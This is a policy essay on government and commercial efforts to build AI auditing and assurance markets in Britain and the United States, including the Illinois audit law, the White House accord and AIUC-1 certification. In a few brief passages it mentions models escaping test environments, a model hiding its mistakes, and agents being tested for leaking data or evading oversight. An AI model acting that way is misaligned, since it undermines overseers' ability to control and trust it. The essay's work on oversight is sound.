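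But the presumption would be the same whether the developer chose the strictest or the most lenient licensed organisation. The developer would still have some reason to choose a careful one, since a court could find that the developer had ignored an obvious danger. That incentive would depend largely on how hard this was to prove, and a victim's lawyers would probably know less about the model than the developer or its verifier. Hadfield and Freedman also warn that voluntary self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules. Optional verification could have the same effect, which would leave the developers with the most to hide free to opt out.

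## The United Kingdom: grants, professional standards and a public testing institute

The British government is trying to build a market for AI assurance without requiring anyone to buy it. Since 2024 it has commissioned market research, funded a measurement centre and begun work to establish a profession of AI auditors. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for free.

### What the £1 billion market includes

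The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the official estimate of the market in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The consultancy Frontier Economics, which produced the estimate, counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain, with 12,572 employees. Their gross value added (roughly their sales minus what they buy from other firms) was £1.01 billion.

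Only 84 of these firms specialise in assurance, and they contribute £360 million of the £1 billion total. The largest group is 225 AI developers that also supply assurance. The rest are 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that do assurance in-house on AI they have adopted. Much of the total therefore doesn't come from independent checking. The count leaves out nonprofits and universities because they don't sell commercial services. Nonprofits, however, do much of the outside testing of frontier models.

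DSIT gives no separate figure for frontier models, but their share is probably small. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, so a typical customer is more likely to be a bank checking its lending software than a company like OpenAI. Among British businesses, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red-teaming.

Frontier Economics calculated that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at the rate of the previous five years, about 18% a year. DSIT described this figure inconsistently. In the minister's foreword, it presented the figure as what Britain could achieve "if action is taken", but in the analysis it said the market could get there even if many of the present barriers remained. If the analysis is right, the market should reach £6.53 billion without any new policy, and a market worth £6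 billion in 2035 would be a disappointment despite having grown sixfold.

A year later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the possible total for 2035 to £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30% a year. That figure depends on Britain removing the barriers to widespread AI adoption, so much of the growth would come from businesses using more AI. DSIT hopes that assurance will encourage adoption by making people trust AI, which would in turn increase demand for assurance. The roadmap doesn't estimate how strong this effect would be.

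Past growth is uncertain too. A government study in 2023 found only 17 specialised firms, so the number seems to have risen fivefold in two years, but some of the increase may come from differences in how firms were counted. Frontier Economics put the gap between current sales and possible demand at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion.

These numbers are easy to misuse. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits an ecosystem that emerged around the AI Security Institute with creating 12,500 jobs. But the estimate appeared only a year after the institute opened, and nearly all those jobs are at AI developers and specialised firms, many of which have little to do with frontier safety.

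### Four barriers and their remedies

In 2024, DSIT's first concern was weak demand. Only 44% of the business leaders it surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing rules, and many didn't know how assurance could help them. DSIT planned a free self-assessment tool, which it hoped to build into government purchasing, and a website to bring guidance together.

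The roadmap of September 2025 concentrated on suppliers instead. It named four barriers: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation.

Customers can't judge the quality of the AI assurance they are buying. People can already earn certificates in AI assurance, but DSIT found that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The remedy is to create a recognised AI assurance profession.

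Assurance firms also struggle to find staff who understand machine learning, law and technical standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. A firm that does this risks losing the auditor to a competitor, so firms will probably train too few. DSIT's first remedy was a framework listing the skills each role needs, after which it would decide whether to fund training. The framework can help universities design courses, but students would still need funding and a frontier model to practise on.

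Auditors have trouble getting information partly because of misunderstandings about what they need. For example, if an auditor asks a company for everything it has on its recruitment software, the company may refuse for fear of giving away trade secrets, even though the auditor needs only the software's decisions and some facts about the applicants. DSIT wants a map of the information each kind of assurance requires, from a few documents to the inner workings of a model, followed by guidelines on sharing it.

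That should help companies that are willing to cooperate. But a company that knows its software unfairly rejects older applicants has a different reason to withhold the data, and a guideline doesn't give the auditor the power to demand it. DSIT said only that it would explore ways of putting the guidelines into practice later.

The fourth barrier is that testing methods have to keep up with AI, but private investors have little incentive to pay for new ones. DSIT created the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to address this.

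### Why Britain chose to certify people

DSIT considered three ways of showing customers which assurance is good. For a small company that checks recruitment software for bias, professional certification would require each auditor to prove their skills. Process certification would give the company a quality mark for its testing method. Accreditation would require UKAS to assess whether the company as a whole was competent and impartial.

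DSIT preferred to start with people because it thought the market wasn't ready for certifying processes or accrediting firms. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive. Under one international scheme for security products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. A certificate also fixes a method in place while the best methods are still changing, and may give the impression that experts agree when they don't. Accreditation requires technical standards to assess firms against, and few exist for AI assurance. UKAS was already running a pilot for organisations that certify companies' systems for managing AI, but this covers only a small part of the market.

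The choice makes sense given the timing, but it does much less to prevent lenient audits, because a qualified auditor still works for a firm that wants to keep its clients. Staff at Moody's and S&P warned about the mortgage market before 2008, and their employers did not heed them. A profession can help if it expels members who sign false reports and protects those who refuse to sign, but Britain's first step, a voluntary code of ethics, does neither on its own.

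DSIT's worry about locking in methods too early also applies to its own skills framework. A framework is easier to revise than a formal certificate, but getting auditors trained in one method to switch to another may be as hard as getting QWERTY typists to change keyboard layouts.

The consortium meant to do this work started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium's first-year tasks are the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs. Professional certification would come later, probably beginning with auditors. techUK, a trade association, leads the group that represents industry, including companies that build and buy AI. These companies know what is practical, but some will also have an interest in limiting what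 they must show auditors.

By September 2026 all three documents were still in preparation, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026).

### Where the £11 million went

DSIT planned to open the fund's first round of applications in spring 2026. In late September, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

The main award so far seems to have gone to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. In January 2026 DSIT signed a contract with NPL to set up a Centre for AI Measurement, which will run from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) puts the contract's value at £10.5 million before tax. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying that no other supplier was technically able to do the work.

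NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the innovation fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, one national laboratory has received about 95% of the money, leaving £500,000 for everyone else. Neither source says outright that it does, and the government may have added money. The programme for the centre's launch promised news of "future funding and support opportunities", so the centre may also pass on some of its budget.

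Giving most of the money to a measurement institute could be a good decision. If NPL works out how to report the uncertainty in a test result, every evaluator can use the method, so no private firm would have much reason to pay for it. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that a test may show how an AI system performed on one set of data, but buyers also need to know how uncertain the result is and whether it applies to their own situation. Comparable reports would let customers switch between evaluators, and large firms often have no interest in creating shared standards of that sort.

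The contract's targets are much less ambitious than its purpose. For about £2.6 million a year, NPL must produce at least three research outputs and hold at least three events annually, and run a few training sessions and joint projects. It could meet all of these targets even if no evaluator adopted its methods. A better target would be the number of independent firms using a method two years after NPL publishes it, or how closely two firms' results agree when they use it on the same model.

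The centre was also slow to choose what to work on. In September 2026, five months into the contract, it was asking the public which testing problems it should tackle first.

By then DSIT, the department that paid for it, no longer existed. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had split up its work in July. According to the Institute for Government, science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new prime minister's office.

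The assurance programme survived. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the fund as active at the end of July, and the consortium kept working. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* listed a keynote from the business department and an address by the minister for AI at an event on 10 November. The programme probably survived partly because it had a signed four-year contract, which is harder to cancel than a plan or a grant that the old department hadn't yet awarded.

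### Money for suppliers without a duty to buy

In 2024 the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, proposed pairing seed money for AI assurance with a timetable for mandatory standards. The government has provided some seed money but has not set a timetable.

Suppose an audit costs £40,000 to carry out, but a typical customer will pay only £25,000. If the government funds a better testing tool that cuts the cost to £30,000, the auditor still can't sell the audit without losing money. But if the customer knows that from 2029 it will lose a £100,000 contract unless it meets a standard, it will buy the audit even at £40,000, and auditors can start hiring in 2027. The grant then only makes the audit cheaper, whereas without that requirement it has to close the whole gap between the audit's cost and what the customer will pay.

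Standards matter as much as the legal duty. DSIT found that most users of AI assurance want to protect their reputation, and that the public judges technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. Customers protecting their reputation will pay for any mark people recognise, so a legal duty without standards would mostly help lenient auditors.

Britain's market has grown without a legal duty in Britain, which is some evidence against the think tank's view. Four-fifths of the specialised British firms showed signs of growth in 2024. But DSIT also cited research finding that British customers increasingly looked to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when they bought assurance. Part of the British market therefore depends on foreign laws. If the EU weakened its rules, British auditors could lose customers even if British policy stayed the same.

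In 2024 the government said it intended to introduce binding requirements for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI. In September 2026 the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told a parliamentary committee only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary". Neither 2026 statement gives a date, so they are of little use to an investor deciding whether to start an evaluation company.

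A timetable might have failed too. DSIT said in 2025 that technical standards for AI assurance were still developing, so a deadline set the year before could have forced the government to choose between adopting poor standards and breaking its promise. The deadline might also have pushed people to finish the standards sooner. It would be better to set a date for the duty early and let an expert body settle the details closer to that date, as Hadfield and Clark suggest for licensed regulators.

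Grants to suppliers can be enough when customers already want rigorous work and its cost is the main obstacle, as may be the case for a bank that loses money on bad lending software. Grants are much less likely to be enough for tests of whether a frontier model could help criminals or terrorists, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the customer.

The government could also create demand by buying assurance. Its current spending includes no advance commitment to buy tests, comparable to the commitment to buy vaccines that got factories built sooner. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to help set assurance requirements for critical infrastructure, such as power networks, and UKAS to certify firms that meet them. Public bodies would then have a list of approved suppliers, and certification would also help these firms win private customers.

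They want domestic firms to do the most sensitive part of this work. That would keep more of the benefit at home than Germany did with solar panels, but a country with few qualified evaluators would be turning away some foreign ones. The private benefit is also uncertain, because commercial buyers learn little from FedRAMP's assessments of government products.

### Does the AI Security Institute help private evaluators?

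The institute has more than a hundred technical experts and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to the government. It is one of the world's largest suppliers of frontier evaluations and does not charge for them.

The institute helps other evaluators by giving away Inspect, its open-source program for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. If, for example, ten new firms each had to spend £500,000 building such a program before their first test, they would spend £5 million on much the same thing. With Inspect, they can spend that money on designing harder tests, and evaluators who change jobs already know the software.

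Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard and give British firms an advantage, because their staff could work closely with the people who maintain it. The advantage may be small, since anyone in the world can download Inspect. They acknowledge that the program would need sustained government support. That is a permanent public cost, though a modest one if hundreds of evaluators use the result.

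Inspect is free, so it may displace some of the private sales that the government wants to encourage. Technical tools like it are one of the two main kinds of product in DSIT's estimate of the market. This displacement seems acceptable because Inspect also makes it easier to start an evaluation firm. A bigger danger is that everyone comes to rely on Inspect, so that any flaw in it affects all their evaluations.

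UK AISI also awarded grants of up to £200,000 each to 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications, which suggests that many researchers had projects they couldn't fund. The grants were for protecting society and critical infrastructure from AI risks in general, so only some are likely to help firms that sell evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute against becoming a research funder, to avoid overstretching its technical staff.

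Free testing is the most likely source of crowding out. A developer might have time for only three outside teams to test a model before launch. If the institute offers to test the model's hacking abilities for free and a private firm offers a similar test for £400,000, the developer will probably choose the institute, both to save money and to stay on good terms with the government. The firm would lose the sale and may never gain the experience to compete.

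There is little sign that this has happened on a large scale. Much of the other supply comes from nonprofits such as METR, which depends mainly on donations and so has few sales to lose. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought in several outside evaluators while the institute was also testing models. This shows that public and private work can grow together, but it doesn't prove that public testing encourages private work, because the attack on Hugging Face prompted much of the outside evaluation.

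The institute also stays out of most of the market. DSIT says the institute focuses on security risks from advanced AI, not on assurance for everyone who builds or uses AI. A firm that audits hospital software therefore doesn't compete with the institute for customers. The two may compete for staff, although the institute pays less than private employers.

The institute's budget could soon grow. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced another £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much will go to testing. If the institute used the money to test every model more often, private firms could find it harder to sell the same service. It could also hire some of those firms as contractors and check their work, which would bring them business even while it competed with them.

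### Which audits the state should do itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares nine auditing regimes from other industries to work out how governments and private auditors should divide the work of auditing advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because the risks are large, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are costly to check.

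They would leave more of the other work to private auditors under public supervision. That work includes audits of a company's management and security, which are familiar from other industries, and tests that only require using the model from outside. This division suits Britain fairly well. A public team could examine a model's weights for hidden dangerous abilities, while a private firm checks who can copy the weights.

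It also limits the harm from crowding out, because the state would concentrate on tests that a private market is least likely to do properly. The boundary would need regular review. A test for biological weapons may require secret information today and become routine in three years. The institute could then hand it over and move on to something harder, though public organisations don't always give up work readily.

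Stein and colleagues estimate that large jurisdictions such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of employees to do public AI testing well, as they already have for nuclear safety and the life sciences. They also say that public auditors need extensive access to models and facilities. Britain has hired much of the staff it needs, but it has no law that guarantees this access.

The weakness became obvious in September 2026. The White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The institute regained access after 17 days, which would be about two-fifths of the time if a developer allowed six weeks for outside testing before a launch.

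Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer rely on early access, and should put more effort into work that doesn't depend on it, such as Inspect and support for British evaluators. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't replace testing a dangerous model before its release, and private firms that use Inspect also need a developer's permission to do that.

Reliance on developers' goodwill may also affect what the institute is willing to publish. Even though it doesn't depend on developers for fees, it needs access to their next models, and METR is in much the same position. After a harsh report, a developer could refuse the institute access to a later model that the institute considers more dangerous, so it has a reason to be tactful even if its staff are entirely independent.

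Only legislation could give the institute a right to see models, and in November the government was still relying on voluntary cooperation. The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham had asked AI companies to be transparent and was offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. A law could require developers to cooperate with testing before they sold a model in Britain. It would be harder to enforce if Washington had told an American company to wait. Britain would then have to delay the model's British launch, perhaps for weeks after its release elsewhere, or let the company sell it untested.

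## The United States: voluntary pledges to hire auditors and state laws that require audits

Britain's government pays suppliers of AI assurance but does not require anyone to buy from them. The United States has mostly created demand instead. Six companies promised the White House in September 2026 to hire outside auditors, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to buy an audit every year from 2028. The companies will pay for these audits, so they cost the public very little. But the demand may arrive before enough people can do the work well.

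### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) Much of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits".

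Suppose a developer has an alarm that goes off when a model under test tries to reach the internet. Under the accord, the company's engineers would run the alarm, and an internal team would check that it worked and that somebody responded. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would then check the same things. An independent committee of the board would hear from all of them and make sure the company fixed any problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed real cases of models getting out of their test environments.

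The outside auditor has to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If its alarm covers only one of five routes to the internet, but covers it perfectly, an auditor could truthfully give the alarm a good report. SEC staff face a similar limit when they examine rating agencies.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House announced no mechanism for holding companies to the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did agree to meet regularly to work on safety standards, and accepted that turning their promises into law might eventually make sense.

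### A deadline for hiring, but none for auditing

The promises had no deadlines for the first nine weeks. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have its independent board committee meet. (Stan lists SpaceX instead of xAI, the company named in the accord. Elon Musk runs both.) *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as still "nonbinding".

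A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check. An auditor hired that early could point out gaps in a draft, but would then be helping to design the controls it later has to judge. There is also no date for finishing the audit, so a company could sign and announce a contract on 30 December and receive its first report in 2028 without missing a deadline.

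Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. For example, an evaluator might agree to leave out the main risks, and customers might then mistake its narrow report for a general endorsement.

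Desai runs Schellman, the FedRAMP assessor, which also sells accredited AI assurance and so would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. An auditor at A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a case similar to Desai's in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them on price. Both firms have a commercial interest, but Akerlof's argument about hidden quality gives good reason to think they are right.

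In July 2023 seven companies, including four of the present six, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that left the same gap. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they didn't specify who would do the auditing. More than three years later the companies and the government still haven't settled who will do it, which is some reason to doubt that regular meetings among the companies will settle it soon.

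### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. California and New York already had laws on the safety practices of large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The audit duty covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with an equally powerful model and revenue of $400 million would have to publish some basic information about the model, but wouldn't need an audit. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later.

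From the same date, each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must follow its own framework, report on each new model, and summarize for the state the risks from models it uses internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any important departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

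As with the accord, the developer sets much of the standard. If its framework promised a test for biological weapons risk before every release, the auditor would have to report a skipped test but might have nothing to report if the test was weak. The law limits this problem by listing ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the security of model weights and the danger that a model will evade oversight inside the company, but the developer can still promise little on each.

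An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But Illinois doesn't license auditors, and developers choose their own and can replace them after a year. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would disqualify an accounting firm, or whether free use of a developer's models would disqualify METR.

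The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary" for its work, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. The final report must name the people involved and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe in general terms what kind of material it removed and why. The state also gets a redacted copy. Required publication is an advantage over the accord, in which the companies didn't promise to publish anything.

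The penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If an audit cost a developer $2 million, including its own staff's time, skipping the first one would save at least $1 million even after the fine, though the bad publicity might cost far more. An auditor that signs a careless report faces no penalty under the law. The main restraint on such an auditor is concern for its reputation, and the same concern didn't keep credit rating agencies strict.

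Developers also pay fees that cover the state's cost of administering the law. Illinois has therefore created a guaranteed market for audits with almost no public money, but it hasn't set aside any money to train the auditors.

### California, Virginia and Congress

California began with the auditors instead of their customers. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a pair of laws from 2026. SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. (The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers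 on the Illinois and California measures, so it is a friendly witness.)

| Measure | Must developers buy an audit? | Who may carry it out? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | They have promised to, but nobody can enforce it | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator | Companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| Illinois | Yes, every year | A competent third party with no financial interest | Duty begins on 1 January 2028 |
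| California | No | Auditors on the state register | Working groups write the standards |
| Virginia | No | Licensed auditors, if legislators agree | Possible bill in early 2027 |

Illinois thus requires developers to hire auditors without regulating the auditors, and California does the opposite. The two laws might work well together, because several frontier developers are based in California and an auditor who examines them there will probably have to register, even if the audit is for Illinois. How much registration improves the audits will depend on what the working groups decide.

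A federal law looks less likely. At the end of September, Duball said that Congress was at an impasse on AI and that Trump still opposed legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a House task force's earlier proposals were already obsolete. The FRONTIER Act, which would make independent verification a federal duty, is therefore unlikely to pass. The Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections may improve its chances, but it would still need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

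Congress has also tried before to overrule state AI laws, so anyone investing in an audit firm now has to consider that Congress might abolish Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit. Illinois would let developers comply with federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits that are roughly as strict. The accord doesn't seem to qualify, because it isn't legally binding. If Congress overruled the states without requiring audits itself, audit firms would lose their guaranteed customers.

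### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had gone beyond the accord in some ways before it had deadlines. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

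In November, OpenAI made agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Because models change so quickly, a delay can matter as much as a redaction. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a model hides its mistakes, and the developer asks for two months to respond. If the developer replaces the model in April, the May report will describe a model that hardly anyone still uses. The evaluator could refuse the request, but it will want the developer to give it access to the next model. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is therefore too flattering, because those examiners work for the government and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them.

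Arrangements like these would probably meet the accord's original promise, which allows an "auditor or evaluator". It is less clear whether they meet the December commitment to "hire" an auditor, since METR doesn't take money from AI companies. They probably wouldn't satisfy Illinois on their own, because its law requires a signed report on a developer's compliance. An accounting or security firm could check the records while a specialist evaluator tests the models. Desai also thinks audits need both kinds of expertise, and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system.

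### A scale for how thorough an audit is

Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026, before either the accord or the Illinois law. The lowest of its four assurance levels is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception by the company.

For example, suppose an auditor wants to know who has copied a model's weights. In a basic audit, the auditor might read access records supplied by the company. In a more thorough one, the auditor might collect the records directly from the servers. An auditor who had to rule out deception would also need proof that nobody had altered the records and that no other copy of the weights existed on a server the company hadn't mentioned. These requirements help explain why Brundage and colleagues think the higher levels aren't feasible yet.

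The main benefit of a scale is that it would help customers see what they were getting. Under the Illinois law, an auditor who read documents for two weeks and one who ran tests for six months could both report that a developer had "substantially complied". The law requires auditors to describe their methods, but few customers could judge the difference from those descriptions. If each report had to state a level, a hospital could decide that level 1 was enough for scheduling appointments but not for recommending drug doses. Somebody would still have to check that auditors stated the level honestly.

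Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits from the companies they buy AI from. An agency can often do this through its contracts, without waiting for a new law. It could start by requiring level 1 and move to higher levels as methods improve. Losing a $100 million federal contract would also hurt a developer far more than a $1 million fine. But as with FedRAMP, a company may sell the government a separate version of its product. The White House attached no such condition to the accord.

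Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind changes in the industry. Illinois's law is vulnerable to both problems. Auditors compare what a developer did with what it wrote down, which is easy to reduce to a checklist. They also report once a year, so a developer that releases a model every two months will have released six by the next report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings expire in the meantime, but the law doesn't require this.

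### Is there time to train the auditors?

From early December 2026, auditors and developers have a little under 13 months before the Illinois duty begins. A developer must "retain" an auditor each year and publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the law doesn't set a deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, so some of the first reports might not appear until 2029.

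The audits wouldn't require very many people. If the law covered eight developers and each audit took ten people, including three specialists who had tested frontier models, the market would need 80 people, 24 of them specialists. Accounting and security firms could easily find the other 56.

Finding qualified specialists is difficult. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects the law to significantly limit the pool of qualified auditors in the short term. Traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. *Ecosystem Requirements*, by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, cites an AI company's observation that talent is concentrated inside the private labs.

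Thirteen months is probably enough time to prepare for the audits that Illinois strictly requires, but not for the more demanding ones that Brundage and colleagues have in mind. An experienced security auditor could probably learn in a few months to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised. Learning to judge whether the tests were any good takes much longer, because it requires practice at drawing out abilities that models don't normally show.

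Short deadlines also favour established firms. A company with four weeks to meet the December deadline is likely to turn to a firm it already works with. Latham & Watkins advise developers to start looking for auditors now, and to consider whether firms with experience in areas such as cybersecurity audits could acquire the necessary AI expertise by 2028. The law's wording helps established firms too. A large accounting firm might show the required experience by hiring a few AI consultants, but a new group of 15 excellent testers would have to prove that it could follow "generally accepted auditing standards". This advantage could last, because the methods that the first auditors learn may be hard to replace.

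Established firms do have advantages. They already have procedures for handling conflicts of interest and reviewing each other's work. A firm with 5,000 clients can survive losing one, whereas a start-up that gets half its income from a single developer may go out of business if a harsh report loses it that client. But a large firm may hope to sell the same developer consulting services worth ten times the audit fee. The forum of AI evaluators wanted to exclude firms with other significant business of this kind, but the Illinois law might not exclude them.

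Most of the people who know enough to comment on these measures stand to gain from the rules they discuss. Desai's firm already has the accreditations she recommends, Brundage's institute would gain from a standard that requires deep technical work, and law firms such as Latham & Watkins advise companies on how to comply with new rules. Desai and Brundage come from different parts of the industry, so it is more persuasive that both want clear standards for how independent and how thorough an audit has to be.

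Illinois made a reasonable compromise by setting a date 18 months ahead for its audit requirement instead of waiting for California's standards. Without a date, few firms would have had a reason to start hiring, and Britain shows how long a government can spend preparing standards when it has no deadline. A small amount of public money would make the requirement work better. Training 24 specialists at $50,000 each would cost $1.2 million, only slightly more than the largest fine for a first violation. The state could also pay experts to repeat part of a few audits each year.

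Illinois's emergency management agency, which administers the law, must report to legislators by 1 January 2029 and can recommend changes, such as licensing auditors. But if developers wait until late 2028 to hire their first auditors, the agency will have few finished audits to learn from.

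## Business customers and insurers: demand without public money

Illinois will create customers for AI audits by law. Other customers are appearing without a legal requirement, because businesses want to know whether the AI products they buy will leak data or mislead their clients. The effect of public spending on assurance is only what it adds to this private demand. If 200 companies would have had a product tested anyway and a $20,000 voucher persuades 50 more, the government spends $5 million on 250 vouchers, or $100,000 for each extra test. An official who credited the scheme with all 250 tests would overstate its effect fivefold.

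### From SOC 2 to AIUC-1

Software companies already buy a form of assurance, the SOC 2 report, because their customers ask for it. The report covers a supplier's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to a comment published by the California Privacy Protection Agency. AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria. The supplier hires a licensed accountant to carry out the examination and shows customers the report. In October 2026 AICPA began consulting on changes to the criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

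A SOC 2 report on a company that sells an AI customer-service agent might confirm that only ten employees can open customers' records, but it wouldn't show whether a stranger could get the agent to disclose them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 to cover risks like this. Fortune (2025) reported that private investors gave AIUC $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents.

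AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps fill them. It then attacks the agent to see whether the agent invents facts, leaks data or misuses the tools it controls. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

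The audit is annual, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. It also updates the standard quarterly, according to Sensiba, one of the audit firms entering this business. This schedule suits a product that changes every few months much better than the single yearly report Illinois will require.

In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. An accountant examines the company, and AIUC tests the agent. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai considers the combination a promising step, though her firm, Schellman, was the first auditor AIUC accredited.

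### The first customers, and what they are buying

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, put its agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The accounting firm KPMG had one of its AI products certified in August after more than 900 tests, and named the coding company Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey among other certificate holders (KPMG, 2026). BlackLine, which sells financial software, also received AIUC-1 certification in November (Bramwell, 2026).

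Suppliers are also entering the market. The standards company BSI offers the certification (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and PwC UK (2025) launched its own assurance service for AI systems. Fini, another vendor, says most regulated buyers end up asking for evidence about both the agent and the company behind it. All this evidence comes from companies advertising their products, so it shows that some firms think a certificate is worth having, but not how many do or what they pay.

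ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer finished in four weeks. If that holds, each certified platform makes certification cheaper for hundreds of smaller firms without a subsidy.

The quality of the product is less certain. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which of its tools to include. The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this arrangement with companies paying for their own credit ratings.

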